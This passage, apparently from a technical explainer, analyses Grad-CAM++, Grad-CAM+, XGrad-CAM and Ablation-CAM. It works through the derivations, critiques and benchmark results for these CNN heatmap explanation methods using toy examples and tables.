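When the activations in a ReLU network change slightly, the gradients stay constant, and the alphas are constant by assumption. Raising one activation in channel $k$ by $\varepsilon$ therefore changes the right-hand side by $\varepsilon$ times the bracket for that channel, while the left-hand side stays at 1. The equation can keep holding only if every bracket is zero, but then the right-hand side is 0. No constant alphas can satisfy the equation over even a tiny range of activations, so differentiating it is invalid.

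The Grad-CAM++ alphas do not always satisfy the equation they are derived from. The derivation differentiates that equation twice, which removes any part of $Y^c$ that is linear in the activations. Lerma and Lucas point out that adding such a part therefore changes the equation but not the alphas.

For a single activation $x$ with $Y = x^2$, the general formula gives $\alpha = 1/2$, which is correct because $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2x \cdot x = x^2$. Adding $5x$ to $Y$ doesn't change the second and third derivatives, so the formula still gives $1/2$ for $Y = x^2 + 5x$. At $x = 1$, however, the equation becomes $6 = 7\alpha$, so the correct $\alpha$ is $6/7$.

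The alphas in the three-object example fail as well. After division by $Y^c$, the right-hand side of the assumed equation should equal 1. It comes to

$$\frac{15}{17} \cdot 15 + \frac{4}{6} \cdot 4 + \frac{2}{4} \cdot 2 \approx 16.9$$

Dividing every alpha by 16.9 would repair this without altering the heatmap, but the same trick works for any other set of weights.

**An arbitrary scale.** Chattopadhyay and colleagues justify the exponential by saying that $Y^c$ can be any smooth function of the class score. Lerma and Lucas reply that $\exp(\lambda S^c)$ is just as smooth for any positive constant $\lambda$, and that it leads to different alphas:

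$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda\, g^k_{ij} \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

The choice matters a great deal in the three-object example. The table gives each channel's weight as a fraction of the largest channel's.

| | 15 positions | 4 positions | 2 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| $\lambda = 1$ (Grad-CAM++) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
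| $\lambda = 10$ | 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

With a small $\lambda$, the alphas are all close to 1/2, and the weights are nearly proportional to Grad-CAM's. With a large $\lambda$, the weights are nearly equal. The derivation gives no reason to choose any particular value of $\lambda$ in between.

Choosing $\lambda = 1$ is partly defensible because softmax is built from $\exp(S^c)$, so the network does at least use this quantity. But smoothness was the only condition, and many other functions meet it. For example, $Y^c = (S^c)^2$ is smooth and increasing if the class score is positive. In a ReLU network its third derivative is zero, so every alpha is exactly 1/2 wherever the gradient isn't zero. Grad-CAM++ would then weight each channel by a plain sum of positive gradients, up to a constant factor.

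The alpha depends on the product of $\lambda$ and the gradient, so the same table also shows the effect of smaller gradients. With gradients of 0.01 instead of 1 and the standard $\lambda = 1$, the weights have the proportions in the row for 0.01, and the correction for object size almost vanishes. Grad-CAM++ evens out channels only when the gradient times the summed activation is large compared with 2. Lerma and Lucas found that this product is usually small in VGG-16.

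They also criticise the closed form as numerically unstable, because its denominator can come close to zero when that product is near −2. This seems less serious than the other objections. A feature map has no negative values after a ReLU, so the product can be negative only where the gradient is negative. The ReLU in the channel weight discards those positions, along with their huge alphas.

### Is Grad-CAM a special case?

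Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe Grad-CAM++ as a generalisation of Grad-CAM, on the ground that setting every alpha to $1/Z$ gives back Grad-CAM's formula. With that substitution, the weight becomes

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$$

This formula averages the gradients after setting negative ones to zero, a variant that Lerma and Lucas call Grad-CAM+. It gives the same weight as Grad-CAM only if the channel has no negative gradients. The toy channel with gradients of 0.9 and −0.9 gets a weight of 0.1 under this formula and zero under Grad-CAM.

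The closed form doesn't produce alphas of $1/Z$ either, except by coincidence. The gradient times the summed activation would have to equal $Z - 2$, or 194 in VGG-16, at every position that counts toward the weight. Any other value shared by all the alphas would work equally well, because rescaling removes constant factors, but the product would still have to be the same everywhere or small enough to ignore.

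Pooled networks provide a clearer test because CAM's weights account exactly for their class score, apart from the bias. In the toy layer with classifier weights of 1 and 0.5, Grad-CAM recovers the ratio of 2 to 1. For Grad-CAM++, the gradient times the summed activation is 1 in the first channel and 0.5 in the second, so the alphas are 1/3 and 1/2.5. The channel weights are therefore 0.33 and 0.20, a ratio of 5 to 3. Chattopadhyay and colleagues start from CAM's equation, but their weights differ from CAM's on the networks where that equation is true.

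### Replies and alternatives

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Lerma and Lucas or a corrected derivation of the alphas. Eshghi and colleagues discuss Grad-CAM++ without raising their objections. Lerma and Lucas think the idea of weighting positions individually "may still be salvaged", but with a new formula that is numerically stable and properly justified.

Several later methods do compute second derivatives, but for other purposes. SSG-CAM, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, smooths second-order gradients and combines maps from several layers. ADAPT-CAM, introduced in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, sums the gradients of the softmax probability at all positions and differentiates the sum with respect to each activation. This takes one extra backward pass and includes the cross-derivatives that Grad-CAM++ omits.

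ADAPT-CAM gives a channel less weight when curvature is high. High curvature means the gradient changes quickly around the current activations, which makes it a poor guide to how the score would respond to a larger change. This use of second derivatives is coherent, but it is unrelated to the size of the objects in the picture.

Cai starts from a different principle, the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that player joins the others, taken over every possible order of joining. Here the players are the positions in the grid, and the payoff is the network's output. Computing the exact values would take far too long, so Cai approximates the output with a Taylor expansion.

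If the expansion stops at the first order, a position's Shapley value is the sum over channels of its gradient times its activation. HiResCAM computes the same sum before its final ReLU. Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, adds the second-order term, which uses the full matrix of second derivatives, including those between different positions and channels.

In a ReLU network, the curvature in ADAPT-CAM and ShapleyCAM also comes from the function applied on top of the class scores. But for softmax, this curvature involves the gradients of every class, so it contains information that is absent from $g^k_{ij}$ alone. If Cai's expansion is applied to the raw class score, the second-order term is zero, and each position's value is again its gradient times its activation. In the three-object example, this product is 1 at every active position, so the three objects are equally bright without any alphas.

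## What does Grad-CAM++ do in practice beyond dropping negative gradients?

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ does very little beyond dropping negative gradients. It multiplies each positive gradient by its own alpha, but the alphas stay so close to 1/2 that they act almost as a constant factor, which rescaling removes. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* showed this by measurement, and results from eleven other networks are consistent with it. Most of the method's effect comes from dropping the negative gradients, which doesn't always improve the map.

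### Grad-CAM+

Lerma and Lucas found Grad-CAM+, a variant of Grad-CAM that sets negative gradients to zero before averaging, in existing software under the name "Grad-CAM". They added the plus sign to distinguish the two, so someone who runs a program called Grad-CAM may get Grad-CAM+. Their intuition for the method is that a negative gradient marks a position where a feature of another class is present, such as part of a cat when the class of interest is "dog". This is only loosely true, because a gradient can be negative where the channel is not active.

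Splitting each gradient into its positive and negative parts shows how the two weights are related:

$$\frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}) - \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}(-g^k_{ij})$$

The left side is Grad-CAM's weight, and Grad-CAM+ keeps only the first term on the right. Dropping the rest can change the sign of a weight as well as its size. A 3×3 channel with a gradient of 0.9 at one position and −0.9 at the other eight gets a weight of −0.7 from Grad-CAM and 0.1 from Grad-CAM+.

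If every alpha were exactly 1/2, the Grad-CAM++ weight would be $Z/2$ times the Grad-CAM+ weight in every channel, and the two heatmaps would be identical. The heatmaps can therefore differ only if some alphas are not 1/2 where the gradient is positive.

### The measured alphas

The alpha at a position is 1/(2 + p), where p is the gradient there times the channel's summed activation. Lerma and Lucas computed p for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. On a sample image, most values of p lay between −0.2 and 0.15, and the alphas ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53. The alphas also clustered around 1/2 when they ran 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes.

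Only positive gradients count toward the weight, so the alphas that affect the map vary even less than this. A product between 0 and 0.15 gives an alpha between 0.465 and 0.5, so the largest alpha is less than 8% above the smallest.

When the products are this small, Grad-CAM++ barely corrects for object size. In the three-object example, gradients of 0.01 give the largest object a product of 0.15, the top of the measured range. The weights are then in a ratio of about 7.0 : 2.0 : 1, compared with 7.5 : 2 : 1 for plain averaging.

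The products are small because the class score is divided among many channels. In a pooled network, the gradient times the summed activation equals the channel's contribution to the score. If 512 channels share a score of 20, the average contribution is about 0.04, and with ResNet-50's 2,048 channels it is about 0.01. VGG-16 is not a pooled network, but roughly the same should hold if its gradients are not strongly correlated with its activations. The three-object example looks different because it has only three channels, which contribute 15, 4 and 2 to a score of 21. The alphas would work as intended in a real network only if single channels contributed several points each.

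A few channels may have unusual alphas on some images, and those channels matter most to the heatmap. The ranges above can't rule this out because they come from boxplots that omit outliers. Determining whether the unusual alphas matter requires comparing the finished heatmaps.

### How the three methods performed

To compare two methods on a picture, Lerma and Lucas multiplied the picture by each method's heatmap, which darkens the regions where the heatmap values are low. They ran both versions through VGG-16 and divided the class probability for the first method's version by that for the second's. A ratio above 1 means that the first method's heatmap preserved more of what VGG-16 uses to recognize the class.

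They averaged the ratios with a geometric mean, so a ratio of 2 on one picture and 1/2 on another average to 1, instead of the 1.25 an arithmetic mean would give. They kept only the 4,219 pictures for which the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5, so that the classifier's mistakes would not affect the comparison. The table has separate columns for heatmaps that used gradients of the class score and those that used gradients of the softmax probability.

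| Comparison | Class score | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

With softmax gradients, dropping the negative gradients accounts for nearly all of Grad-CAM++'s advantage. With class-score gradients, which Grad-CAM++ prescribes, it accounts for about 70% on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 6% is small but well outside sampling error for 4,219 pictures, so "equivalent" slightly overstates the result in this column.

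The alphas should matter less with softmax gradients. Cai notes that these gradients shrink toward zero when the network is nearly certain of the class. Smaller gradients make the products smaller, which moves the alphas even closer to 1/2.

Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+ perform almost alike on average, but with class-score gradients their maps can still differ noticeably on a given picture. The logarithm of the ratio between the two methods had a standard deviation of 0.41 with class-score gradients, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. With softmax gradients, the standard deviation was 0.11, a factor of about 1.12.

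Neither method reliably beats Grad-CAM on individual images. The logarithm comparing Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM had a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.64. If the logarithms were normally distributed, Grad-CAM would have done better on more than a third of the images.

Lerma and Lucas argue that this kind of test is fair for comparing methods even if it is a poor way to judge explanations, since similar heatmaps produce similar darkened pictures. That is true, but two quite different heatmaps can also preserve the same probability. The near-constant alphas are therefore stronger evidence that the heatmaps are alike, and the ratios show that the exceptions have little effect on average.

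### Other networks

Lerma and Lucas tested only VGG-16 and left other networks to future work. Cai's later benchmark fills much of that gap, although it never mentions Grad-CAM+. It includes LayerCAM, which sets negative gradients to zero and multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position. At the last layer of a pooled network, all the gradients in a channel are equal, so LayerCAM multiplies the whole channel by one number, and that number is the Grad-CAM+ weight. LayerCAM's results there are Grad-CAM+ results under another name. (For the first six networks below, Cai lists them under GradCAM-E, which is identical to LayerCAM when no activation is negative.)

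Cai used all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and explained the class the network predicted for each. One measure was average drop, the mean percentage fall in the network's confidence when its input is the image multiplied by the heatmap. Rises in confidence count as zero, and a lower score is better. For scale, random channel weights scored 67.35 on ResNet-50.

| Network | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM+ | Grad-CAM |
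|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.86 | 19.84 | 18.73 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.27 | 14.26 | 13.84 |
| ResNet-101 | 13.17 | 13.18 | 12.83 |
| ResNet-152 | 12.62 | 12.59 | 12.44 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 12.54 | 12.59 | 12.19 |
| MobileNetV2 | 18.92 | 18.96 | 18.27 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 30.42 | 30.58 | 24.95 |

Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+ never differ by more than 0.16 points. Cai also tested four Swin Transformers, which are not convolutional networks but do pool their last features, and found a gap of at most 0.11 points. These figures are averages without a measure of spread, and Cai took gradients of a combined score, the class score plus the logarithm of the softmax probability. Even so, two substantially different methods would be unlikely to agree this closely on eleven networks.

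In the last column, both methods did worse than ordinary Grad-CAM, which keeps negative gradients and had a lower average drop on ten of the eleven networks. The exception was the largest Swin Transformer. On VGG-16, Cai's results favor Grad-CAM++, as Lerma and Lucas's did, but only slightly (22.44, against 22.67 for Grad-CAM).

A likely reason for the reversal is that in a pooled network, Grad-CAM's weights are proportional to the classifier's own weights when the gradients come from the class score, so setting negative weights to zero discards correct information. In VGG-16, Grad-CAM averages gradients from positions that the dense layers treat differently, and negative gradients where a channel is inactive can cancel positive ones where it is active. Dropping the negative gradients prevents that cancellation but also ignores some real evidence against the class.

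### Alphas in the millions

Some alphas are far from 1/2. Lerma and Lucas found values as extreme as −83.78 and 42.94 on their sample image, and about −1.4 million and 560,000 across ImageNetV2. They see no reason to give a position so much importance just because its product is close to −2.

The formula is unstable when the product is close to −2. An alpha of 560,000 means that the product differed from −2 by about 0.0000018. That is only about fifteen rounding steps in 32-bit arithmetic, so an error of one step would change the alpha by several percent.

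However, these extreme values never reach the heatmap if the activations come from a ReLU, because they occur only at negative gradients, which the channel weight discards. Where the gradient is positive, the denominator is at least 2, and

$$0 < \alpha^k_{ij} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

The upper limit applies only when the whole channel is inactive, and then its weight has no effect. The only remaining problem is a product of exactly −2, because the software would then multiply an infinite alpha by the zeroed gradient and get an undefined result. Code can avoid this by skipping negative gradients before computing alphas.

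The alphas are no longer guaranteed to be bounded when activations can be negative, as they can be before a layer's ReLU. In Cai's tests on ResNet-18, the average drop (lower is better) after the ReLU was 19.86 for Grad-CAM++ and 18.73 for Grad-CAM. At the last convolutional layer, before normalisation and ReLU, it was 28.75 and 20.03. Unbounded alphas may explain some of Grad-CAM++'s deterioration, though LayerCAM, which has no alphas, also got worse, to 23.33.

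### Grad-CAM++ without its ReLU

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ with negative gradients included by removing the ReLU from the channel weight. On PASCAL VOC 2007, this version had an average drop of 32.43%, against 28.54% for Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did better on 73.91% of the images.

Lerma and Lucas cite this test to support their view that Grad-CAM++ owes its results to using only positive gradients. The test supports that view less than it seems to, because Grad-CAM also uses negative gradients and performed best. Including negative gradients therefore can't by itself explain the poor result.

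If the alphas were constant, Grad-CAM++ without its ReLU would reproduce Grad-CAM exactly, because each weight would be half the sum of the channel's gradients, which is Grad-CAM's weight times $Z/2$. The whole gap between 32.43% and 28.54% must therefore come from variation in the alphas. They vary little where the gradient is positive, at least at the sizes measured in VGG-16, so the alphas on negative gradients are the most likely cause.

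Even moderate negative gradients get too much weight. A product of 0.15 gives an alpha of 0.465, while a product of −0.15 gives 0.541, so the negative gradient counts 16% more than a positive one of the same size. With products of 1 and −1, the negative gradient counts three times as much. As the product falls toward −2, alpha grows without limit. Below −2, alpha is negative, which turns evidence against the class into evidence for it.

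Take a VGG-16 channel whose activations add up to 100. Let the gradient be 0.0015 at 195 of its positions and slightly negative at the last one:

| Last gradient | Its alpha | Half the sum of gradients (Grad-CAM) | Grad-CAM++ without ReLU | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0198 | 50 | 0.14 | −0.85 | 0.14 |
| −0.0202 | −50 | 0.14 | 1.15 | 0.14 |

Changing one of the 196 gradients by 0.0004 flips the weight from strongly negative to strongly positive, but barely changes the weights from the other two methods. In both rows, the channel's weight is at least six times as large as it should be, so the channel could dominate the heatmap or black out every region where it is active.

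Large alphas are the most likely cause of the bad result, but there is no direct proof. Lerma and Lucas found large alphas even on a single ordinary image, though they did not report how many channels were affected. Repeating the test with every alpha kept between 0 and 1 would show how much of the damage comes from the extreme values. The existing test shows that the alphas need the ReLU, but not that negative gradients make a heatmap worse.

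### What negative gradients contribute

When every channel weight and activation is zero or positive, the weighted sum can't be negative anywhere, so the final ReLU changes nothing. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) point out the same redundancy in Score-CAM and Opti-CAM, which get their channel weights from a softmax. The redundant step is harmless, but the same conditions prevent any channel from lowering the map at any position, so Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM++ can ignore evidence against a class but can't subtract it.

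This matters when a channel responds to more than one class. Suppose the toy layer has a channel for fur, active on both the dog and the cat, and a second channel active only on the cat:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the network be a pooled one, with classifier weights of 1 and −1 for "dog". Fur counts for a dog, and cat features count against it. Up to a constant factor, the methods give these weighted sums:

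| Method | Weighted sum for "dog" |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4, 2, 0 / 2, 1, 0 / 0, 0, 0 |
| Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM++ | 4, 2, 0 / 2, 2, 2 / 0, 2, 4 |

Grad-CAM uses the second channel to remove the cat from the first. The other two methods set the second channel's weight to zero, so the cat comes out exactly as bright as the dog. The alphas don't change this, because they only multiply positive gradients.

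One could recover the missing evidence by making a second map from the negative gradients alone, with their signs reversed. In this example, the second map would highlight the cat, so the bottom-right corner would be bright in both the map for "dog" and the map against it. Subtracting the second Grad-CAM+ map from the first, before any rescaling, gives Grad-CAM's weighted sum.

Cai objects to dropping the negative parts before the sum, because a position's Shapley value includes channels' negative and positive contributions. Only the total shows whether the position counts for or against the class, so the ReLU belongs after the sum, as in Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. Cai thinks Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM tend to find the foreground of a picture whatever the class, which makes them good at locating objects but unreliable as explanations.

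The benchmark is consistent with this. On ResNet-50, Cai's measure of how much of the picture a heatmap lights up was 41.2 for Grad-CAM++, 41.7 for Grad-CAM+ and 38.4 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+, which both drop negative gradients, left more of the picture visible to the network but preserved slightly less of its confidence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' results are also consistent with this. On a network whose output cannot depend on the bottom of the picture, Grad-CAM++ put more heat there than Grad-CAM did, 28.8 against 22.7 on their measure.

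## How does XGrad-CAM follow from sensitivity and conservation?

Fu and colleagues started from two axioms. Sensitivity requires a channel's total contribution to the map to equal the drop in class score when that channel is set to zero. Conservation requires the whole map to add up to the class score. XGrad-CAM's weight comes close to satisfying both on the last layer of VGG-16 and takes no longer to compute than Grad-CAM's. Ablation-CAM, which removes each channel in turn and measures the result, does better by Fu and colleagues' own criterion but takes far longer.

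### The two axioms

Let $T_k$ be the summed activation of channel $k$, and let $D_k$ be the drop, the amount by which the class score falls when every activation in the channel becomes zero. Removing a channel that counts against the class raises the score, so its drop is negative. In the weighted sum, channel $k$ contributes $w_k A^k_{ij}$ at each position and $w_k T_k$ in total. The axioms are then

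$$\text{Sensitivity:} \quad w_k T_k = D_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

$$\text{Conservation:} \quad \sum_k w_k T_k = S^c$$

Fu and colleagues justify sensitivity by arguing that a channel must be important if the score falls a lot without it. Conservation is meant to ensure that the feature maps, rather than some unexplained factor, account for the score. It is the same equation that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used for Grad-CAM++, with $S^c$ in place of $Y^c$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assumed the equation held for the network and differentiated it, while Fu and colleagues aim to choose weights that satisfy it.

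The name "sensitivity" comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients. The axiom in that paper is much weaker than Fu and colleagues' version, which requires one exact attribution value. The 2017 axiom requires only that a feature get a nonzero attribution if an input differs from a neutral baseline in that feature alone and the network's output differs too.

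XGrad-CAM can fail even the weaker version. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so any weight that averages gradients is also zero, even though setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 1.

### When the axioms conflict

Suppose a layer has one channel for wheels and one for handlebars, each with a summed activation of 2, and the network needs both to recognise a bicycle:

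$$S^c = \mathrm{ReLU}(T_1 + T_2 - 3)$$

The score is 1, and removing either channel lowers it by 1, to 0. Sensitivity therefore requires each channel to contribute 1, for a total of 2. Conservation requires a total of 1, so no weights can satisfy both.

The opposite happens when either channel is enough, as in

$$S^c = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - T_1 - T_2)$$

The score is 2 with both channels and stays at 2 when either one is removed. Sensitivity therefore requires an empty map, while conservation requires a map that sums to 2.

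Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They define Sensitivity-n, which requires the attributions of any $n$ features to add up to the fall in score from removing all $n$ together. Fu and colleagues' sensitivity is the case $n = 1$, with channels as the features. The methods Ancona and colleagues studied satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear, because a single number per feature can't also represent interactions between features.

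Sensitivity and conservation can conflict even in a linear network if it has a bias. In a pooled network, the drops add up to $S^c - b^c$, so weights that satisfy sensitivity give a total that differs from $S^c$ by the bias $b^c$. Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this by requiring completeness, which means that attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

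Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, use Shapley values to account for interactions between channels, treating each channel as a player in a cooperative game. In the bicycle example, removing either channel first lowers the score from 1 to 0, and removing the other then changes nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each channel 1/2. These values add up to the score, but neither equals the drop of 1 from removing that channel alone.

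### From the axioms to a formula

Since both axioms can't hold in general, Fu and colleagues add up the errors and look for weights that make the total small:

$$\phi(w) = \sum_k \left| D_k - w_k T_k \right| + \left| S^c - \sum_k w_k T_k \right|$$

Measuring the drops would take one forward pass per channel. Fu and colleagues avoid this with an identity that holds for any layer of a ReLU network:

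$$S^c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij} + B$$

$B$ is the sum of the biases of all the layers above the feature maps, each multiplied by the gradient of the class score with respect to its unit.

To prove the identity, look at what each kind of layer does:

- A linear layer outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, and the weights are the derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs.
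- A ReLU either passes its input on, with a derivative of 1, or outputs zero, with a derivative of 0. Its output is its input times the derivative in both cases.
- Max pooling passes on the largest value in a block with a derivative of 1 and ignores the rest.

Every output is therefore the sum of the inputs times their derivatives, plus a bias in the linear layers. Substituting one layer's expression into the next multiplies the derivatives along each path, which is the chain rule. Repeating this substitution from the class score down to the feature maps gives the identity, which is exact even though the gradient describes only small changes.

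Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) had already published the identity for a network's input, with a shorter proof, in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by a positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ gives gradient times input on one side and the output on the other. The proof treats biases as extra inputs. Readers can check the identity on their own images with a script that Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) released with their code.

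For the bicycle, every gradient is 1, so gradient times activation adds up to 2 in each channel. $B$ is −3, and 2 + 2 − 3 gives the score of 1.

Now let $G_k$ be gradient times activation summed over channel $k$, and let $R_k$ be the difference between the drop and $G_k$. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$\phi(w) = \sum_k \left| G_k - w_k T_k + R_k \right| + \left| \sum_k \left( G_k - w_k T_k \right) + B \right|$$

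If $R_k$ and $B$ were zero, choosing $w_k T_k = G_k$ would make both parts vanish. That choice is XGrad-CAM's weight:

$$w_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}$$

### The two terms left out

$R_k$ can be nonzero only if removing the channel switches a ReLU above it on or off, or changes which value is the largest in a pooling block. Otherwise all the gradients stay the same, and removing the channel lowers the score by exactly $G_k$. For the bicycle, removing either channel switches off the only ReLU. The score drops by 1 and $G_k$ is 2, so $R_k$ is −1.

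Fu and colleagues measured both terms on 1,000 images, as fractions of the drops and of the class score. The averages were small in the last spatial layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. But Inception-v3 and ResNet-101 are pooled networks whose score is linear in the last feature maps, so $R_k$ has to be zero there and $B$ is only the classifier's bias. Only the results for AlexNet and the two VGG networks therefore test whether the terms are small.

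Both terms are large in early layers, which makes sense because these layers have many more biases and ReLUs above them. The derivation therefore doesn't justify using XGrad-CAM there. Srinivas and Fleuret also count the running averages in batch normalisation as biases, and they found that these are often much larger than the explicit biases.

A small average doesn't guarantee that $R_k$ is small for every channel. Fu and colleagues found exceptions, usually in channels whose removal hardly changed the score, and they argue that these channels have little influence on the map.

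Jung and Oh point out that the derivation covers only ReLU networks. With a smooth activation function, a unit's output is no longer its input times the derivative. Srinivas and Fleuret treat the difference as an additional bias, which keeps the identity true but gives no reason to expect $B$ to be small.

### What the weight measures

Scaling every activation in channel $k$ by $1 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small, changes the class score by about $\delta G_k$ and the channel's total activation by $\delta T_k$. XGrad-CAM's weight is the ratio $G_k / T_k$, which is approximately the change in score per unit of activation added by this scaling.

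For the channel that responds to dogs' ears, this kind of growth strengthens the response where the picture shows ears, whereas Grad-CAM's even shift also raises it in places without ears, such as the sky.

The formula is also a weighted average of the gradients, in which each position counts in proportion to its activation. After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so the weight lies between the smallest and largest gradients at the active positions. The formula is 0/0 for a channel with no active positions, so the released code adds 0.000001 to the denominator.

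The table uses the earlier toy channel, for which Grad-CAM's average was wrong. The channel's activations sum to 9, and it has a single dense layer above it. Gradients not listed are zero.

| Gradients | Grad-CAM weight | XGrad-CAM weight | Channel's contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at top left | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 at bottom right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 at top left, 1.2 at bottom right | 0.1 | −0.13 | −1.2 |
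| 0.9 at top left, −0.9 at bottom right | 0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

XGrad-CAM's weight has the right sign and size in every row, since multiplying it by 9 gives the channel's contribution. Grad-CAM's weight has the right sign only in the top row.

XGrad-CAM is exact here because the dense layer is linear. In a nonlinear network it can be inexact, because removing a channel is a much bigger change than slightly rescaling it. Ancona and colleagues show that removing a feature lowers the score by the feature's value times its average gradient between zero and that value. The same holds for a whole channel, so the drop depends on the score's response along the entire path, while $G_k$ uses only the response at the end. As the wheel channel grows from zero, the bicycle's score stays at 0 until $T_1$ reaches 1, then rises by the same amount as $T_1$. The average rate is 1/2, but the rate at the end is 1,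 so XGrad-CAM assigns the channel twice the actual drop in score.

### Is the weight optimal?

Fu and colleagues say that XGrad-CAM satisfies the axioms "as much as possible", though they describe the formula itself more cautiously as an approximate optimum. One can check how close it comes, because the smallest possible value of $\phi$ is easy to find. For any weights,

$$S^c - \sum_k D_k = \left( S^c - \sum_k w_k T_k \right) + \sum_k \left( w_k T_k - D_k \right)$$

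The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values (the triangle inequality), so

$$\phi(w) \ge \left| S^c - \sum_k D_k \right|$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the score and the sum of the single-channel drops. It doesn't contain the weights, so no choice of weights can bring the total error below it.

Ablation-CAM reaches this bound. In the version that Fu and colleagues use, its weight is $D_k / T_k$, so the sensitivity error is zero and the conservation error is exactly the gap. For the bicycle:

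| Method | Channel totals | Sensitivity error | Conservation error | $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrad-CAM | 2, 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheels only | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

XGrad-CAM's total error is five times the minimum. The bottom row shows a problem with the criterion itself, because ignoring the handlebars completely minimises $\phi$ just as well as treating the two channels alike. Whenever there is a gap, we can divide it among the channels in many ways without increasing $\phi$, so even minimising $\phi$ exactly would not determine the heatmap.

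But a large $\phi$ doesn't necessarily mean a bad heatmap. Three of the four rows, including XGrad-CAM's, give identical heatmaps after rescaling, because only the ratio between the two weights matters.

XGrad-CAM is best understood as a fast approximation to Ablation-CAM. Fu and colleagues timed both methods on VGG-16, where Ablation-CAM has 512 channels to remove. Ablation-CAM took 0.735 seconds per picture, while XGrad-CAM took 0.021, the same as Grad-CAM. According to Eshghi and colleagues, a later variant called Ablation-CAM++ saves time by removing channels in groups.

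This result depends on the version of Ablation-CAM. Desai and Ramaswamy, who introduced the method, defined the weight as the drop divided by the size of the feature map, but Fu and colleagues note that Desai and Ramaswamy roughly replaced that size with the class score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also divide by the score, as do Jung and Oh. Dividing by the score violates sensitivity because the channel's total becomes $D_k T_k / S^c$, which counts large activations twice, through the drop and through the feature map.

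### The measured errors

Fu and colleagues measured how far each method departs from the axioms on the ImageNet validation set, using the last spatial layer of VGG-16 and the class the network predicted. They divided the sensitivity error by the sum of the absolute values of the drops, and the conservation error by the absolute value of the class score, then averaged each over the images.

| Method | Sensitivity error | Conservation error |
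|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 0.145 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 |

XGrad-CAM's errors come from the two terms that the derivation leaves out. Because $w_k T_k = G_k$, its sensitivity error is the size of the $R_k$ relative to the drops, and its conservation error is the size of $B$ relative to the score. On this layer, the errors are about 8.5% and 5.1% respectively, which seems acceptable.

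Ablation-CAM has zero sensitivity error by definition. Its conservation error of 0.145 is the gap from the optimality argument, so the sum of the single-channel drops differs from the score by 14.5% on average. Biases cause some of this gap, and interactions between channels cause the rest.

The two columns can't be added directly because they have different denominators. Adding them gives 0.136 for XGrad-CAM and 0.145 for Ablation-CAM, which seems to contradict the bound. Some drops are negative, so their absolute values can add up to more than the score. If that sum is more than about 1.1 times the score, XGrad-CAM's total error is larger than Ablation-CAM's, as the bound requires.

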